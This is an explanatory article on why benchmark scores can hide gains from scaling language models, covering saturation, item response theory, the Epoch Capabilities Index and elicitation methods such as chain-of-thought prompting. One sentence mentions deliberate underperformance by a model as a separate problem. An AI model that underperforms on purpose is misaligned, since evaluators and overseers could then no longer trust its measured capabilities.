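# How Gains from Scaling Language Models Can Be Hidden by Saturated Benchmarks and Outdated Elicitation Methods

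## The claim, and the debate it came from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have improved these models largely by using more computation to train them, and have tracked the improvement with standard tests. The claim is that test scores can stop rising even while this scaling still produces gains. A model trained at larger scale may be able to do new kinds of work and still score about the same as its predecessor. The old tests may have no room left to show a gain, and the prompts, training and software that would let the model do the new work may not exist yet.

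The claim in this form comes from an online argument around the turn of 2025, shortly after employees of several AI companies told reporters that their newest and largest models were disappointing.

### The basic terms

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a short word or part of a longer one. After "The capital of France is", for example, it should learn to give "Paris" a high probability. "Scale" here means the amount of computation used in pretraining, usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

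A pretrained model continues text, so when given only an exam question, it may well produce more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves on tasks, for example by turning it into a chatbot that answers questions. The developer either shows the model examples of good answers or rewards it for outputs that score well, which is called reinforcement learning.

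A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In natural-language inference, a long-standing kind of benchmark, the model reads two sentences, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is performing", and judges whether the second follows from the first. The score is the share of pairs it judges correctly.

Elicitation covers everything people do to get a model to show what it can do: the wording of the prompt, post-training, tools, and the number of tokens the model may use. A model may get an arithmetic puzzle wrong when it must answer at once but right when the prompt tells it to write out the steps first, even though its parameters are the same. A scaffold (or harness) is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages the text it receives, and runs it in a loop. One simple scaffold takes a screenshot, passes it to the model, carries out the mouse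 click the model chooses, and repeats this until the job is done.

A model's accessible capability is what it can do in practice with a given elicitation method. Every benchmark score measures accessible capability for only one task class, meaning a kind of work that needs its own elicitation. Answering short questions, repairing software, and operating a computer are separate task classes.

### What the scaling laws cover

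The expectation that bigger training runs would bring better models rests on the scaling laws. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late 2024 news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes them. Research from 2020 found that performance rises predictably with the size of the model, over a range from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and with the amount of training data, from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 added that a developer with four times the computation should use it to double both the size of the model and the amount of data.

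"Performance" in these results means prediction error, or loss. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. The usual form of the law is

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

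where C is the computation spent on training, E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 0.05 and that a model sits 0.50 above the floor. Ten times the computation multiplies that distance by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and brings it to 0.45. A further tenfold brings it to 0.40. The gains are regular but they get more and more expensive, and that much was in the law from the start.

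The law predicts loss, and no formula converts loss into anything a user would recognise, such as points on a bar exam or the ability to book a flight. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a drop of 0.05 could come from better guesses at surnames or from following a long proof. The researchers also had no theory to explain the fitted curves, and they left open whether the curves would continue beyond the sizes they had tried.

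A very large training run can therefore disappoint in two ways. The loss may be higher than the scaling law predicts, which means the law has failed. Or the loss may match the prediction while benchmark scores barely improve, which means the law held and only the expectations people based on it were wrong. The hidden-gains claim depends on the second case.

### The disappointments of late 2024

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* gathers press accounts from unnamed staff at three companies. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Google staff said the next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than they had expected from the extra data and processing. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and people inside the company said the model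 was not as good as it should have been for its size and cost.

Meanwhile, all three companies were moving effort away from pretraining. OpenAI had released o1, a model that was built on the existing GPT-4o and does better by using more computation while it answers. Google was looking for other ways to raise performance. Anthropic was working on agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps.

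It is hard to know how much weight to give this. According to the article's subtitle, scaling laws are breaking down, but the staff accounts concern performance against expectations, and none of them includes a loss or a test score. An outsider could not tell whether the scaling laws had failed or the models had only fallen short of expectations. Statements from the heads of the companies did not settle the question either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence that progress was levelling off, though he added that it could stop at any time, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "There is no wall." Both were raising money on the expectation of continued progress. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own laboratory, thought that the age of scaling had given way to one of discovery.

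The article also gives an explanation that doesn't involve hidden abilities, which is that good training text was running out. OpenAI had tried to make up for the shortage by pretraining Orion on synthetic data (text written by other models), but according to its staff, this made Orion too much like the earlier models.

### Ruthenis's argument for a plateau

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, turned these rumours into an argument that capabilities had levelled off near GPT-4. It is more careful than most talk of a "wall", because it does not depend on the Orion story alone. In condensed form it runs:

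1. Scaling laws hold the training method fixed. With a better method, a model of a given size can match one ten times larger that developers trained the old way.
2. This has happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-2.5-70B and Llama 3 have, on his figures, about 70 billion parameters each, fewer than GPT-3, and they are at least as good as the GPT-4 of early 2023. Better methods were worth a whole tier.
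3. So a model of GPT-4's size, trained with the methods of late 2024, ought to stand where a tenfold larger model would have stood with the methods of early 2023. Call that level "GPT-5".
4. Such models exist, and the step up to them from the early GPT-4 is dramatically smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
5. The next tenfold increase should therefore bring no more than this, and probably less.

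Ruthenis made one exception, for o1 and its successors, which their developers train by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. He accepted that these models had pulled ahead in those areas. In all others, he saw developers finding cheaper ways to reach the same frontier but not advancing it.

Ruthenis named the argument's main weakness. The small models in step 2 may owe their quality to training on the outputs of larger ones. If so, step 3 fails, because a GPT-4-sized model could not be improved to the next tier in the same way when no larger model existed for it to learn from. He thought this hardly improved the conclusion. If better methods cannot advance the frontier, scaling up pretraining is the only general method left, and judging by Orion, it was yielding less than people had hoped.

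Another commenter under Ruthenis's post estimated that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A well-proportioned successor might have used 6 × 10^25, and better methods might have made each FLOP three times as effective, which gives nine times GPT-4's effective computation. The increase from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, to GPT-4 was about 67-fold. By these estimates, the models then on sale were a little under one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4, while GPT-4 was nearly two beyond GPT-3. If capability grows with the logarithm of computation, as this commenter assumed, people should have expected a jump about half the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

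This answers only part of step 4. The same commenter estimated that the unreleased models of late 2024 had up to 45 times GPT-4's effective computation, nearly as large an increase as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet those models were also rumoured to be underwhelming. The figures are guesses, as the commenter said, and so much else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 that we can learn little from the comparison about what computation alone contributes.

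Ruthenis raised another puzzle after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model at about GPT-4's level, for a reported $5.5 million, against a supposed $100 million for GPT-4. He argued that if two very different methods and budgets produce the same result, perhaps all pretraining runs end up at that level. The reply he got was that the match was partly a selection effect, since people would have been discussing an earlier DeepSeek model instead if it had been the first to reach that level. The reply also said that on equal hardware and at equal numerical precision, the difference in cost was closer to threefold than twentyfold, and that with logarithmic returns a threefold difference changes a model's performance very little.

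Another participant observed that the public could not tell which of three explanations was right. The companies might have added too little compute, found too few efficiency improvements, or run into diminishing returns in capability as effective compute grew.

### The "unhobbling overhang"

One reply to Ruthenis offered an explanation not on that list. It starts from "unhobbling," a term coined by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that pretraining gives models considerable raw abilities that users cannot readily access. Unhobbling refers to changes that make those abilities usable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolds. He treats it as one of three sources of growth, alongside more computation and more efficient algorithms.

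The reply's author thought Aschenbrenner was treating pretraining and unhobbling as what economists call substitutes, but acknowledged that this was only one reader's interpretation. Two inputs are substitutes if increasing either one raises output even when the other stays the same. On this view, better pretraining would make models more useful even if elicitation methods did not improve, and better elicitation would make an unchanged model more useful. Improving both would help more than improving either alone.

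The alternative is that scaling and elicitation are complements, like lorries and drivers. A haulier with nine drivers who buys a tenth lorry moves no more freight, and anyone who looked only at the freight would conclude that adding lorries no longer helped. On this view, each new tier of pretraining brings abilities that require new elicitation work. A developer who scales up the model but reuses the previous generation's methods will leave most of the new abilities out of reach, and the results will look like diminishing returns. The overhang is the period when elicitation methods lag behind the model.

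Work on elicitation methods tends to start late, because it is worth doing only once a model arrives that could benefit from them. Nobody working with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have put much effort into letting it operate a computer or reason at length, since it would plainly have failed with any amount of help.

The reply's main example is operating a computer. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a model that is, for the first time, good enough to use a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The model is probably also excellent at short, narrow tasks such as natural-language inference, but the previous generation had already reached the top of those benchmarks, so they can't show the improvement. The new ability doesn't show up either, because using a computer requires a scaffold that supplies the screenshots and carries out the clicks, as well as training to work that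 way, and neither exists yet. When the company ships "computer use" as a feature some months later, the gain appears all at once and seems to come from the feature rather than from pretraining. The reply's author expected this to be the normal course of events, because more capable models tend to show their advantage on longer tasks with more contact with the real world, and those tasks need the most preparation.

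In late 2024, companies were reportedly complaining of diminishing returns from pretraining while investing heavily in o1-style reasoning and computer use. If pretraining and this other work are substitutes, the companies had lost one source of growth and were looking for another. If they are complements, pretraining seemed to yield less because the work on reasoning and computer use was unfinished, and the companies were investing to finish it.

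Both readings fit both facts, so choosing between them requires comparing old and new models under both old and new elicitation methods. The reply to Ruthenis offered the overhang only as "one possible answer". Its only direct support was its author's impression that the helpful-assistant character created by post-training was usually a greater limitation than the intelligence of current models.

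Some evidence that elicitation methods can arrive long after the ideas behind them comes, surprisingly, from Ruthenis. He was puzzled that o1 had come so late. People had discussed reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning throughout 2022 and 2023, and the finished method seemed to him to involve nothing clever, so he didn't understand why no company had built it into GPT-4. He was told that "simple ideas often require tremendous amounts of effort to make work", and his own guess was similar. An overhang requires such a lag, but the lag does not show that larger models had anything further to elicit.

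In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. By then he granted that larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills that are hard to define, but he doubted that developers could scale much further much faster. He also proposed judging pretraining's contribution by the areas where a new model has improved least, since improvement there comes only from pretraining. This rule is sensible if pretraining and the other sources of improvement are substitutes, but it fails badly if they are complements, because a gain from pretraining would then stay hidden in the areas that nobody has worked on.

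### Two causes, two remedies

The computer-use example combines two failures that can occur separately. The first is benchmark saturation. The new model can do the tasks and the elicitation is adequate, but the score has almost no room to rise because the previous model was already close to the maximum. Harder questions of the same kind would show the difference between the two models.

In the other case, the elicitation method fails to bring out the new ability, so revealing it takes better elicitation, not a harder test. For example, without a working scaffold, the old and new models will both score close to zero on a demanding test of computer use, even though the test leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

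Neither failure justifies assuming a gain wherever a score is flat, and scores can also overstate a model's ability. Ruthenis relayed a check of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems serve as a benchmark. Small models had done surprisingly well on it, and a search for three of its problems found identical or very similar ones already on public websites.

Deliberate underperformance by a model is a separate problem, because saturated benchmarks and outdated elicitation methods can hide gains even when the model does as well as they allow.

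## How a saturated benchmark hides improvement

A test score runs from 0% to 100%, while ability has no obvious top, so working out what a score can hide requires a rule for converting one into the other. Exam designers have long had such a rule in item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models linking a hidden trait, such as knowledge or stress, to people's observed answers. In its simplest form, applied to a whole benchmark, the rule is

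p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where p is the share of questions that the model should get right. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. As ability rises further, the score climbs towards 100% but never reaches it. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose a larger training run raises a model's ability by one unit, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 whatever the starting score. If the old model scored 50%, the new one should score 73%, a gain of 23 points. If the old model scored 95%, the same improvement raises the odds from 19 to 1 to about 52 to 1, but the score should rise only three points, to 98.1%. A model that scored 2% should also gain only about three points, reaching 5.3%. The small gain from 95% still cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.9%, which can matter a great deal in tasks with many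 steps, where small gains compound.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of a benchmark that is too hard to distinguish two models and one that is too easy. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and the later o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

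### Chance and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is only a sample of the questions its designers could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. If the models are equally able, the difference will stay within 1.96 of these combined errors about 95% of the time. For a benchmark of 200 questions, this gives:

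| Old score | New score | Difference in points | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 9.3 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Only the first difference is larger than its margin of error. In the other two cases, an evaluator would have to report no reliable difference, even though the new model is better by the same amount. A longer test makes the gain easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an evaluator needs about 66 questions if the old model scores 50%, and about 540 if it scores 95%.

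These margins are calculated as if the two models had taken separate tests. Because both models usually answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose the old model missed ten of the 200 questions and the new one missed four. If all four were among the ten, the new model did better on all six questions where the results differed, and chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 3% of the time. But if the old model had got one of those four right, the new model did better on seven questions and worse on one, and the probability rises to about 7%. Question-level records can therefore recover some of the lost sensitivity, but Ho and colleagues note that only overall scores are available for many benchmarks.

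Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower its real ceiling. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model will score 95%, and readers of the leaderboard will think it can still gain five points. A score above the real ceiling is a warning sign, since a model can get there only by matching the key's mistakes, perhaps because those answers were in its training text. Guessing raises the floor, to 25% on four-option questions. On a test with both faults, scores range only from 25% to 95%, so the gain that added 23 points in the middle of the curve adds 16.

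Errors in automatic grading can have the same effect. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs faults in real software and a set of tests checks the repair. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that these tests rejected correct repairs on many of the tasks models often failed. Evaluators also found grading errors in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A benchmark can therefore be saturated at a score well below 100%, and usually nobody knows the highest achievable score until someone checks the failed questions by hand.

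### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current results, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public.

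A benchmark is saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but higher scores may be attainable, the benchmark has only stagnated. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, is an example of stagnation. Its top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Stagnation can come from noisy grading, a test that is insensitive to differences between the models, or limits in the models themselves. A new method of training or testing may end it.

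To put a number on this, the study compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, so R is the gap between first and fifth place relative to the noise. The index is 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The study calls values from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and values above 0.9 "very high".

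The study calculates SE in an unusual way. Instead of the number of questions n, it uses an effective sample size of √n, so a benchmark of 200 questions counts as if it had about 14. The 60 benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With n itself, the SE on the largest would have been so small that even tiny gaps looked decisive. Another argument for some such discount is that leaderboard scores also vary with the prompt and the scaffold, and extra questions don't reduce that variation.

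In the 200-question example, the best score is 98.1% and the fifth best is 95%. With √n, the standard error is 6.8 points, R is 0.45, and the index is about 0.81, which counts as high. With n, the same scores give a standard error of 1.8 points, an R of 1.7, and an index of about 0.05, which counts as low.

Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions of the index and found that the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, has an index of 0.77, which puts it in the "highly saturated" band. Yet its first and fifth models were 3.9 points apart on 1,000 problems, and the ordinary 95% margin for that difference would be about 2.7 points, so by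 the usual standard the benchmark could still distinguish them.

With that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The count includes stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones, because the formula uses the best score so far in place of the benchmark's ceiling.

The findings on what makes a benchmark last are weaker than the study's abstract suggests:

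- Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% had a high or very high index, against 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, though age was among the most consistent predictors once the researchers considered all the properties together.
- Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. But n is part of the formula, so some of this effect is built in.
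- Keeping the test data private made no visible difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.
- Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The crowdsourced ones were older on average, so age and authorship are hard to separate.

The study lists ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the expert-written benchmarks that were still unsaturated. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5% on the first version, according to *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

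A high index may mean that the benchmark is hiding differences between the top models, or that five companies have reached the same level. A second benchmark can help distinguish these cases. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other there but spread across 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So models that tie on one benchmark are not necessarily equal. But developers reported most of these scores themselves, and a difference in science doesn't show that the models also differ at repairing software.

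### Joining many tests on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks on a single scale, so that a harder test can take over where an easier one stops being useful. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method. They give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

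score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply once models are capable enough to answer them, and the benchmark saturates soon afterwards. Scores rise more gradually on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, so it can separate models over a wider range.

The difficulty of each test is estimated using models that were run on more than one test. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and model A gets 50% on the easy one. Model B gets 88% on the same test, which puts it two units above A. B gets 50% on a harder test, so that test must be two units more difficult than the easy one. Model C gets 73% on the harder test, which puts it one unit above B and three above A, even though A and C were never run on the same test.

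Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The formula then gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Almost two and a half years of progress would therefore appear on WinoGrande as a gain of only ten percentage points.

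The published ECI uses the same method on a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. By June 2026 it drew on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

Near-ceiling scores still carry some information about a model's capability, but much less than scores in a benchmark's sensitive range. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a toy model of the ECI. A score in the sensitive range puts a hypothetical new model at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The toy model probably exaggerates the loss of precision, because it assumes equal noise everywhere on the curve, whereas real scores vary less near the ends.

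The models that held the highest ECI when they came out, from o1 onwards, are these, in Epoch AI's data:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | (fixed point of the scale) |
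| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI has since given GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is a gain of about 24 points over o1 in less than two years, which is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The intervals of neighbouring models mostly overlap, so the data don't establish that Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro. But the bottom of Claude Fable 5's interval is more than 15 points above the top of o1's. The scores of the best available models therefore kept rising after 2024, whatever happened to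 pretraining.

### What the index leaves open

The ECI shows that scores rose, but not which input raised them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.1, and o1, the reasoning model OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scores nearly 14 points higher without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

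Reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Later reasoning models may also have had better pretraining, and non-reasoning models benefit from post-training too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and says only that the two "roughly" coincide.

Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training computation by using three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family share a training recipe. On average, ten times the computation raised ability by about 0.39 units, with estimates for individual families ranging from about 0.28 to 0.46. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of 0.39 would raise a score from 50% to about 60%, but from 95% to only 96.5%, a difference of three questions in 200. This suggests that a tenfold increase in training computation could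 barely change the score on a nearly saturated benchmark. The trend may not hold for much larger training runs, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to check whether it changes with scale.

A single ECI score also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent at its own work. A developer that trains with particular benchmarks in mind can also raise a model's ECI without raising the model's general ability as much. ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the curves. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one Epoch AI table and 153.1 in another.

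The ECI handles benchmark ceilings far better than poor elicitation. It combines scores that evaluators got with particular prompts, scaffolds and amounts of computation, which often differed between models. If none of those setups brings out a new skill, the skill adds nothing to the index, however many benchmarks it includes.

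## Why a new model may need new prompting and training

How much a better elicitation method would raise a model's scores depends on how the method and the model's raw ability combine. The two views in the overhang debate imply different rules for how they combine.

On an arbitrary common scale, the simplest rule for substitutes is a sum:

accessible capability = model + method

The simplest rule for complements is the smaller of the two numbers:

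accessible capability = min(model, method)

Suppose a larger pretraining run raises the model from 4 to 6, and later work on elicitation raises the method from 4 to 6. Each rule then gives four results:

| | Sum, old method (4) | Sum, new method (6) | Smaller, old method (4) | Smaller, new method (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (4) | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| New model (6) | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

Under the sum, the new model beats the old one by 2 with either method. Under the other rule, both models score 4 with the old method, and the new model beats the old one by 2 only with the new method. The old model still scores 4 with the new method because its ability limits it.

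An evaluator can check which rule is closer to the truth by subtracting what the new method adds to the old model from what it adds to the new one. The difference is 2 − 2 = 0 under the sum rule and 2 − 0 = 2 under the minimum rule, so a larger gain for the new model favors the minimum rule. A negative difference would suggest that the method supplies something the new model already has.

A positive answer is not enough to establish an overhang. The two models must also have scored about the same under the old method, or the gain would not have been hidden. For example, if capability were the product of the two numbers, the four results would be 16, 24, 24 and 36. The new method would add 12 to the new model's score and only 8 to the old model's, but the new model would already have scored 50% higher than the old one under the old method.

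Percentage scores can mislead here, because the same gain in ability adds far more points in the middle of the scoring curve than near the bottom. A method that helped a weak model and a middling one equally would seem to help the middling one more. Comparing the odds of a right answer avoids this problem.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The best-known case that fits this test dates from 2022. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models eight solved examples before each question. In the standard version, each example consisted of a question and its answer. In the chain-of-thought version, the same examples also showed the steps in between. The models had no extra training. These are results for two families of Google models on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and MultiArith, a set of arithmetic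 problems that take several steps:

| Model (parameters) | Benchmark | Answer-only examples | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8 billion | MultiArith | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA 68 billion | MultiArith | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA 137 billion | MultiArith | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM 8 billion | GSM8K | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62 billion | GSM8K | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540 billion | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |

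LaMDA nearly fits the minimum rule. With answer-only examples, a model 17 times larger scored barely two points more, and anyone who used only that prompt would have concluded that scaling did nothing for multi-step arithmetic. PaLM is a milder case. Its largest model beat its smallest by 13 points under the old prompt and by nearly 53 with worked steps. The shape of the scoring curve does not explain the wider gap, because worked steps multiplied the odds of a right answer by about six for the largest PaLM and four for the middle one, but slightly reduced them for the smallest.

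The small models did worse because they wrote fluent but illogical steps that led to wrong answers. The large ones mostly reasoned properly. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct GSM8K answers and found faulty reasoning in only two. They also read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B, which in most cases had misunderstood the question or skipped a step. PaLM 540B fixed a substantial share of these errors. This suggests that scale had improved the model's understanding of the questions, and that prompting it to answer immediately gave it little chance to use the improvement.

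Two control experiments support that interpretation. Scores stayed about the same when the model was told to write a row of dots before its answer, which added tokens without reasoning. They also stayed about the same when it was told to give its reasoning after the answer.

With the same old prompt of answer-only examples, the same models did improve greatly with scale on easier problems. On word problems that take a single step, LaMDA went from 8.0% at 8 billion parameters to 73.2% at 137 billion. The flat result therefore held for one class of task, and an evaluator who checked a neighbouring class would have had reason not to read it as the end of scaling. Wei and colleagues' intuition was that worked steps help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is fairly flat. This fits the overhang, which predicts that a flat curve will rise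 once the method changes.

A prompt can also fail because of how it was written, even when the model can do the task. When the researchers tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a working chain-of-thought prompt, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

Suzgun and colleagues reported a similar pattern later in 2022 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. On several of these tasks, scores did not improve with model size unless the prompt asked for written steps. The test also works for scaffolds, and CORE-Bench later provided an example.

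Developers have since moved the written steps from the prompt into training. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the standard way to get strong chains of thought is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and training reinforces the attempts that were right. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how a base model (one with no post-training) can learn from some mathematics problems to write out full chains of reasoning. It then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, including BIG-Bench Hard.

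This makes the two-by-two test harder to run. In 2022 anyone with access to two models could run it by swapping prompts. Now the "new method" may be a training run, which takes a large budget and access to the base models. Where no program can check the answers, the new method may not exist yet, so a flat score on such tasks is weaker evidence that the model has stopped improving.

### Elicitation priced in training compute

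A different approach is to measure the benefit of better elicitation by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to compare prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a new technique, C′ is the estimated training compute that a model would need to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

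Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's tools had a gain of more than 20 on those tests, though the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

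They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Training a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of instruction-following but none on many other language benchmarks.

The measure assumes that enough training compute could substitute for the technique. This is always true under the sum rule, but it may be false under the minimum rule. With a method of 4, for example, raising the model from 6 to 600 leaves the score at 4, so C′ does not exist. LaMDA's answer-only scores on MultiArith did not rise between 68 and 137 billion parameters, so extrapolating them would never lead to the 32.4% that the 68-billion-parameter model reached with worked steps.

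The gain can also differ between models in the same family. PaLM 62B with worked steps beat PaLM 540B without them, so the prompt helped that model more than an almost ninefold increase in parameters did. The same prompt made PaLM 8B perform worse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of enhancements depends on scale and that many work only on sufficiently large models. They calculated each gain at the model size used in the paper that introduced the technique, so their figures show how much the technique helped a particular model. That model's successor may benefit much more.

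### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on a task usually improves its score, but the gain could come from abilities the model already had or from what the new examples taught it. One way to tell these apart is to limit how much training can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

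At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. A new mathematical skill seems unlikely to fit into that, so the pretrained model probably already had most of what it needed. But "up to half" is the best case, and part of such a gap may be due only to formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to put its answers in the expected form.

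A second approach looks at how fast the model learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that an ability the model has but doesn't show can look exactly like one it lacks, if all one compares is behaviour before training. They propose adding up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model predicts fresh ones:

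EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

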